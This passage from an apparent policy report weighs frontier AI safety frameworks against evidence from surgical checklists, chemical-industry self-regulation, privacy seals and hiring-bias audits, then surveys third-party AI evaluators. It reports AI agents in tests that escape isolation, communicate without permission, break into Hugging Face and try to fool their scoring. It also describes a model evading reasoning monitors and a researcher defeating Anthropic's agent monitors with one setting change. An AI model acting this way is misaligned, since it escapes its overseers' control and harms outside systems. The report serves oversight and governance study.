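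No known framework required this. Moonshot wasn't one of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, and unless it has adopted a framework since, it can't have been following a threshold in one. Criticism may have played a part. British and American government institutes had tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was also open-weight, so anyone could download it. A developer can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers, which gives it more reason to remove a dangerous ability during training.

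Moonshot's decision shows that a company can give something up for safety without a framework. A framework could still have been useful, because Moonshot released a model that scored far higher than its predecessor, and a threshold might have required it to do more or to wait.

Comparing many similar companies, some with frameworks and some without, would be better, but only a few companies build frontier models, and most of the leading ones have frameworks. The companies that adopted them first were probably already more worried about safety, so they might have behaved more cautiously without them. Comparing two models from the same company, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, avoids part of this problem, but the more dangerous model would tend to get more attention even without a framework.

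The available cases are also a biased sample. Companies have much more reason to announce that they held a model back than that they considered doing so and decided against it. In most of these cases, the only account of the motive comes from the company. Minutes or launch plans written before the decision would be better evidence than a blog post written afterwards, but outsiders rarely see them.

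### When the danger arose during testing

The incidents of 2026 show what happened under the frameworks, not only what companies decided. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on tasks on their own) had communicated without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly looking for ways to fool the automated scoring of their test.

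OpenAI had anticipated something like this in its 2025 framework, which warns that a model with High cyber abilities and enough autonomy could get around isolation and monitoring, weakening the company's ability to control every other risk. For models at that level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". The tests that led to the break-in were certainly large-scale, since they involved tens of thousands of agents, but it is unclear from the framework whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI also reads the requirement as applying only to models that have long-range autonomy as well as High cyber abilities.

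OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company ran these tests without the safeguards it used for customers and without its monitors. Some safeguards had to be reduced, because a test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to. But monitoring could have stayed on, since it would not have stopped the model from doing its task. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

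It's less clear whether the models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI has described Astra, which had no part in the incident, as its first Critical model, so it has not given that rating to the internal research model that did most of the damage. Yet the agents found unknown flaws and carried out an attack on a real company without human direction, which sounds close to the framework's definition of Critical. OpenAI could answer that the definition is about what one model can do, whereas hundreds of agents pooled their work here. It could also dispute whether the systems they attacked were "hardened".

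Thresholds based on ability may also be a poor way to catch this kind of problem. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed after repairs. A finding that the model was better at hacking would have fed into the framework's process, but someone had to tell people with the authority to stop the tests that the model showed signs of ignoring restrictions.

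A day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, it described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted material online, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

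Under its framework, Anthropic addresses the risk of models acting on harmful goals mainly by promising to describe that risk in its reports. This could help the company notice a pattern across many tests, but it wouldn't by itself interrupt a test that was going wrong. The suspension of internet access was a direct response to incidents, so it is weak evidence that the framework had any effect.

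OpenAI's changes after the break-in were more extensive. It strengthened the isolation of its tests, quarantined the internal model's weights and expanded its monitoring. It also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If the most serious type of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level has no such deadline. The company wrote the 30-minute rule only after an accident, although its framework already described the danger.

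Some evidence suggests that Astra itself behaves better. OpenAI built a test based on the break-in, using tasks so difficult that a model might try to cheat. Sol tried to get into systems outside its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test was a simulation without the usual cyber safeguards, and OpenAI designed it after learning what had gone wrong, so the results are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

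The new monitoring also has a weakness, because it relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The 2025 framework addresses this in a list of abilities that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. If a model that is High or Critical in some field can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would still work.

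## What checklists, certificates and mandated audits achieved in other fields

Researchers have studied safety schemes at hospitals, chemical plants, websites and employers, all of which are far more numerous than frontier AI developers. The results range from fewer deaths in surgery to a seal of approval held by websites that were less trustworthy than those without it.

### One checklist, two results

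The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some are checks on drugs and equipment, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others are mainly meant to get people talking, such as having everyone give their name and role.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a checklist for surgical teams in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers what happened when hospitals across the province adopted checklists, most of them a Canadian version. Ontario's government had required hospitals to report publicly how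 often they used one.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, each with a local project leader and management support | 101, nearly all that perform surgery |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not a significant change) |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not a significant change) |
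| Evidence of use | Teams took all of six tracked safety steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the original one. Its margin of error includes a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not a near-halving. Differences in patients' risk don't explain the difference in results either. Ontario's patients were at lower risk on average, since 61% had day surgery, compared with under 10% in the eight hospitals. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the checklist was introduced, slightly more than in the eight hospitals, and 1.58% died afterwards.

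The explanation that matters most for AI is that staff in Ontario may have ticked off the checklist without really using it. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and the province didn't require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme. More than a third introduced the checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting became compulsory. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted the compliance figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

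Checklist records can differ greatly from what staff actually do. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared patients' records with video of 45 gynaecological operations, recorded in one operating room in 2021. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the video. One room may not be typical, but an audit of its records alone would have overstated how much of the checklist staff completed.

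It's harder to show that faithful use saves lives. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations. The odds of death for patients in those operations were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist, but the odds were no lower for patients whose teams skipped some or all of it. Selection probably explains much of this difference, since a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the checklist.

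The original study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and people often perform better when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not a researcher was in the room, but the teams without a researcher filled in the data sheets themselves, so they knew about the study too.

The results for individual hospitals are also puzzling. One hospital's staff took all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication or the effect of being studied could explain this. Another hospital didn't complete all six steps for any patient in either period, but its complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. One step, giving antibiotics on time, may explain most of that drop, since its teams did so for 96% of patients, up from 30%,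 and surgical infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies and reports mixed results. *Safety of surgery* reports that meta-analyses consistently find fewer deaths and complications with checklists, but rates the overall confidence in them as critically low. A checklist probably helps somewhat when a team uses it as intended, while requiring hospitals to report its use may change little besides what they report. However, Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it late, which counts against this interpretation.

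### The chemical industry's promises

Responsible Care resembles AI safety frameworks more closely, because an industry wrote it for itself. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for instance, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

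In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme's effect on pollution. They used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Firms with dirtier plants than predicted were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they have stronger evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

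The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have cited its own falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked, and only the comparison with non-members would have shown otherwise. AI developers can similarly cite safeguards they have added since publishing a framework as proof that the framework works.

Later work found a worse effect on pollution and a better one on accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they used factors that should affect membership but not directly affect a plant's pollution. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

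The same two economists found the opposite effect on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants using one method and 0.66 using another. The first estimate is more than four times the second.

One possible reason for the split is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Companies would then have had much more reason to adopt the programme's advice on accidents than the rest of its advice. If AI developers behave similarly, their frameworks should work better against dangers that hurt the developer directly, such as theft of its models, than against those that mostly harm other people.

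In 2005 the programme began to require independent certification of every participant. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and finds no statistically significant effect from the requirement. This counts against the view that self-regulation needs only outside checks to work. But the study covers accidents, which the programme seems to have been reducing already, and not pollution.

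King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees credits with making nuclear accidents less likely. The institute had few members, who competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

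### Who buys a privacy seal

In the 2000s, websites could display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman used a separate set of safety ratings to compare certified sites with uncertified ones. He found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

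This can happen without the seal making any site worse. A famous bookshop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. An unknown site that collects addresses for spammers could gain a lot, so it has more reason to apply. A certifier with strict checks would reject it. But Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier paid for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant, a conflict that credit-rating agencies also face.

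TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. They could both be right, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still be dubious. Edelman's ratings also covered site safety more broadly than TRUSTe's privacy standards did, so his results don't prove that TRUSTe ignored its own rules. But in 2014, TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers through the seal programme.

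The more worried AI companies may have been the first to adopt safety frameworks. But a developer with a good reputation needs an outside evaluator's approval less than one that has just had an accident. If developers can choose whether to seek approval, and from whom, its value depends heavily on how often evaluators refuse it.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of certain software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must hire an independent auditor to test the software for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

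The main measure in the audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a program selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply fully however low its published ratio is.

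For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits in late 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices to applicants, including 11 with both. They found published audits for 14 of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software outweighs every other factor in a decision, overrules a human's conclusion or is the sole basis for the decision. Two employers could use the same program and only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't apply to them. The researchers call the result "null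 compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit was required.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, scored below that. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though possibly because it had stopped using the software.

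Employers may have had good financial reasons not to publish their results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while publishing evidence of bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Employers whose results show bias therefore have the strongest incentive to hide them, even though those are the results the public most needs to see.

Even a published audit can be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and what that evidence means. Employers also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow.

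The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, although nobody knows whether its human recruiters are fairer than the software.

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a critical review by the New York State Comptroller. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, city officials examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

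### Conditions for a real effect

None of these studies isolated what makes a scheme work, because nobody assigned sanctions or outside checks at random. The conditions below are inferences from a few schemes that differed in many ways.

A scheme is more likely to succeed if its steps are known to work. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving antibiotics at the right time cut surgical infections by 33% to 88%, so the checklist only had to get staff to give them on time. Frontier AI mostly doesn't meet this condition. Developers have some evidence that particular safeguards block particular attacks, but nobody has measured how much any step in a framework lowers the risk of catastrophe.

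Someone also has to measure the outcome, preferably with a measure the company didn't choose. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government made every large plant report its emissions in the same form. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so frontier AI doesn't meet this condition either. Government institutes that run the same tests on several companies' models come closest to meeting it.

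The surgical evidence is most useful on whether people follow a procedure faithfully, because outsiders can rarely confirm this at a frontier developer. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help, but an auditor who reads only the records could still make the mistake that the operating-room video exposed. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary biology model, records that testers tried hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. An evaluator who had watched a few randomly chosen tests would know much better whether that was true.

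Sanctions for AI developers are partly in place. Responsible Care had almost none, while the nuclear institute could call on a regulator with the power to close a plant. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives King's later view that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from governments or campaigners. The European AI Office has powers of roughly this kind over developers, and California can fine them. Neither has yet shown that it will punish a developer for departing from its framework.

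AI law does better than the privacy seals or Local Law 144 at settling who has to take part. California and New York define covered developers by computing power and revenue, which leaves much less room for argument than an employer's description of how it hires. But developers keep a similar discretion once they are covered. A company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI decided that its clause on extra safeguards didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. When a company publishes no safeguards report for a model, outsiders often can't tell whether it skipped the report or didn't need one, which is the same problem of null compliance.

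### Harms too rare to count

Even if frontier AI met all these conditions, nobody could study it the way the surgical checklist was studied. The death rates in the eight hospitals represent about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 afterwards, across nearly 8,000 operations. That was just enough to detect a large effect. Severe AI harms are so rare, and potentially so large, that waiting for enough of them to compare would mean allowing the very harms that safety measures are meant to prevent.

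Suppose twelve developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and good frameworks would halve it. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 30% without the frameworks and about 55% with them. Ten years with no catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the frameworks worked, because that outcome is less than twice as likely with them as without them. The models would also have changed greatly in that time, whereas surgeons were doing much the same operations before and after the checklist.

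The alternative is to count smaller events, such as models escaping test environments, safeguards failing or alarms going unanswered. These happen often enough to study, but their frequency may not rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. Responsible Care, for example, would have looked like a success if judged only by accidents but a failure if judged by pollution.

Counts of incidents also depend on how hard a company looks for them. King and Lenox worried that members of Responsible Care might have seemed dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. An AI developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so comparing the totals could make the more careful company look worse. The comparison would be more informative if an outsider had first checked that both companies monitored their models to a similar standard.

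## Choosing an evaluator

An outsider who wants to know how closely a company monitors its models has to see the company's internal systems. One who wants to know how much virology a model has learned can test it from another continent. The right evaluator therefore depends on the question. Here are six questions that people might ask about Larch:

| Question | Kind of work | Skills | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
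| Could Larch help a novice make a biological weapon? | Capability test | Biology; drawing out a model's full ability | A version of Larch that rarely refuses |
| Can an attacker get past its protections? | Test of safeguards | Hacking and jailbreaking | Whatever a real attacker would have, and sometimes more |
| Does the evidence show that the risk is low? | Review of a risk report | Judging test design and arguments | The unredacted report and the evidence behind it |
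| Did the developer follow its framework? | Audit of adherence | Auditing, interviewing and some technical knowledge | Dated records and staff |
| How did Larch escape from a test? | Incident inquiry | Forensics; analysing large volumes of logs | Logs, transcripts, staff and the model involved |
| Do the developer's internal controls work from week to week? | Embedded assessment | A mixture of the above | Roughly what an employee doing similar work has |

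For a capability test, an evaluator can repeat the developer's tests or run its own. Repeating them can expose scoring mistakes and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. But Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that this may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. An evaluator's own tests depend less on the developer's records and can reveal abilities the developer did not look for, but they still take time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days and narrowed its plans, but then got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says such work often needs at least 20 business days.

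People who test safeguards have to think like attackers. If Larch is available only through its developer's website, testers may need little more than an account and a lot of patience. But attackers can retrain open-weight models, and Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people designing tests of such models need access equivalent to the attackers'.

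Reviewing a risk report is like refereeing a scientific paper. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers had seen some non-public material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. It did not conclude that the risk was high, and a reviewer who runs no tests would struggle to show that it was. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that producing evidence and judging it take very different skills. On this view, there is little reason for the people who try to break into a developer's systems to work for the organisation that assesses its overall risk.

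Audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks are much rarer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes current outside assessments as mostly tests of what models can do, and proposes extending them to the whole organisation, including security and governance. To check a promise about outside testing, an auditor would compare it with access logs and ask the testers what they received. Someone on the audit team would also have to know enough about testing to notice if the testers had been given a weakened version of the model.

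In the best-known incident inquiry, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did get a fuller set of transcripts after asking for one.

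An embedded assessment is defined by its access, so it can include any of the other kinds of work. In the first one, in March 2026, a METR researcher tested safeguards by spending three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw in which changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot this flaw.

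METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their hard reasoning in writing, so METR concluded that these models would find the same attack very difficult.

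Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for this kind of access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to do embedded work, but the paper is right about the timing.

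### A few dozen suppliers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the best known are small nonprofits. METR focuses on whether developers could lose control of their models, and SecureBio focuses on biology. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and the nonprofit Transluce examines how well developers' own tests work.

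METR's funding has grown fastest. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, also raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025.

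Staff are harder to find than money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, calls hiring the central constraint on its work, because METR competes for researchers with AI companies whose pay is rising steeply. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic, equivalent to about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. A few more arrangements of this size would occupy nearly all of that staff.

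Commercial firms can probably expand more easily. Vals AI, a startup that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a far larger consulting company. Anthropic has hired Faculty to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. But even a large consulting firm may have few people who can draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

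The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other governments have much less capacity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no standing body for testing AI in African settings that combined a permanent team, a mandate of several years and its own computing power. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but public records show no dedicated computing power. Short grants can pay for a good evaluation of one model, but they don't keep a team together to keep testing the model as it is updated.

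Public bodies also rely on outside evaluators. The European AI Office needed results from tests of models' ability to manipulate people before its new powers took effect in August. The charity Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to Apart Research, a research group, to fund the team doing the tests.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for audits. Without shared standards, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

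### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the best attempt so far to map this market. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per system card.

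The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had chosen evaluators at random.

Some overlap in funding beyond chance is to be expected, because few donors know this field well and they would naturally support the same few established groups. Coefficient Giving, for example, is a principal supporter of FAR.AI, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI makes some of the tests that evaluators use, including one it built with METR. A change of strategy at one foundation could therefore affect several organisations at once and influence which risks people study,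 even if the foundation never comments on a result.

The study can only include what evaluators and funders disclose, which is its main limitation. It also starts from system cards, so it misses tests that developers left out of them, including many that outsiders ran without an invitation. Counting evaluations also gives a benchmark run in an afternoon the same weight as an evaluation that took months. The 68% is therefore a good measure of who ran the tests that developers cite, but not of how much outside scrutiny their models received.

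A related study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, suggests that it also matters which subjects developers choose to evaluate. It looked at subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs, using 186 reports that developers published with their models, 248 outside sources and interviews with developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in areas such as environmental impact it was declining. Even a good evaluator that specialises in one of these subjects may find that no developer wants to hire it.

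### Selection by invitation

Developers currently choose their own evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations only "as appropriate" in their frameworks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

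AI developers have so far chosen respectable evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses models during training. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls OpenAI's partners credible, although he argues that the arrangement falls short of what the company's chief executive promised.

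A developer won't necessarily stop inviting an evaluator that criticises it. METR (2026) announced its unfavourable review of the automated-research argument in May, and by October Anthropic had given it closer access than any other evaluator. But METR takes no payment from AI companies and would be hard to replace. A small firm that depended on one developer for most of its income might not have published the same conclusion.

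A developer can also manage criticism without excluding anyone. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers shape the public picture through the access they give and the results they feature in system cards. He thinks they have used somewhat frightening results to their own advantage. A finding that Larch is alarmingly good at biology also advertises Larch, so its developer's willingness to publish that finding is weak evidence that it would welcome one with no such benefit, such as a finding that it ignored an alarm.

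New evaluators are at a disadvantage. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. To work that fast, an organisation needs tests ready and staff free, and an existing relationship with the developer helps. A newcomer without access also can't easily build the track record that would earn it access.

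Established evaluators and developers also tend to know each other. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before evaluating AI for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.

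*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of a monoculture in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. Barring everyone with ties to a developer would leave very few qualified evaluators. Adding someone from a field such as nuclear safety or accident investigation to each evaluation team seems more practical.

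### Taking the choice away from developers

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer invites | Quick, and the evaluator may already know its systems | The developer can avoid strict evaluators |
| Government selects | The developer can't shop around | Slow contracting and political pressure |
| Random assignment | Nobody can steer the choice | Needs several qualified evaluators for each job |
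| Several evaluators in parallel | One evaluator's mistake is easier to notice | Uses scarce staff, and evaluators may share a blind spot |

British financial regulation offers a model for having the government choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person". The authority can appoint the reviewer itself or leave the appointment to the firm, and the firm pays in both cases.

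In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect auditors chosen by their clients to be lenient so they are hired again, and auditors appointed by the state to compete on quality. They concede that public tendering is inflexible and that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work, which gives them conflicts of interest too.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate fund that would assign evaluators to companies. An independent committee would first check which evaluators had the skills, security and staff for the job, then choose among them by rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

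A random draw would limit the developer's influence a little more than rotation, because a company that knows the rotation schedule could time a release to get the evaluator it prefers. Suppose six evaluators are qualified to test Larch and one of them is lenient. If the developer chooses, it might pick the lenient one every time. With a random draw, its chance of getting that evaluator is one in six for any one model and one in 216 for three models in a row.

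Random assignment loses its value when the pool of evaluators is small. If only one organisation can do a difficult biology test, it will be chosen every time. When evaluators change often, each new one also has to learn the developer's systems, and METR's discovery at Anthropic depended on knowing those systems well. Random assignment therefore suits standard capability tests and yearly audits better than embedded work.

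Evaluators can catch each other's oversights only if they examine the same thing. OpenAI gave its four evaluators mostly different tasks. Apollo Research, for example, looks for models covertly working against their developers, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Dividing the work lets the evaluators check more, but if Transluce overlooks a gap, the others may have no reason to look for it.

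Suppose instead that three evaluators test Larch for the same dangerous ability, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3%. If they all use the same technique to draw out the model's abilities, that chance could be close to 30%. A developer that wants assurance should therefore choose evaluators who use different techniques, even if they are less famous. It should also publish all their results, because otherwise it could feature only the most favourable one.

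It is better to have a second evaluator repeat the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold, because testing everything three times would soon exhaust the available staff. The Frontier Model Forum describes this selective approach to replication as the more common one.

Having one evaluator examine several developers can also be useful. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report, using internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Reaching a conclusion about all four companies would have been much harder if each had chosen its own evaluator and questions.

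### The most sensitive tests

Some tests require information that a government won't share widely or that a developer can't safely send outside its offices. To find out who should run them, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were severe and uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large firms. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies judge the evidence and share the job of collecting it with the plants' staff.

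Frontier AI has many of these features. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially tests that examine a model's internals as well as its answers. A public body can have security clearances and a legal right of access, and it doesn't need the developer to invite it back. Private evaluators, under public supervision, could do most of the other testing, along with audits of governance and security.

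The argument from secrecy is strong for a narrow set of tests. Thurnherr and colleagues note that private organisations struggle to develop tests at scale with classified material and, in some areas of national security, can't use the most sensitive material at all. But they warn against overestimating the need for clearances. A test involving secret data on engineered pathogens would need classified information, but a test of whether Larch can help a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure may not.

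Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. They estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff. It would have to recruit many of them from the same small pool as METR and the developers, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that government bodies can face salary caps and political shifts.

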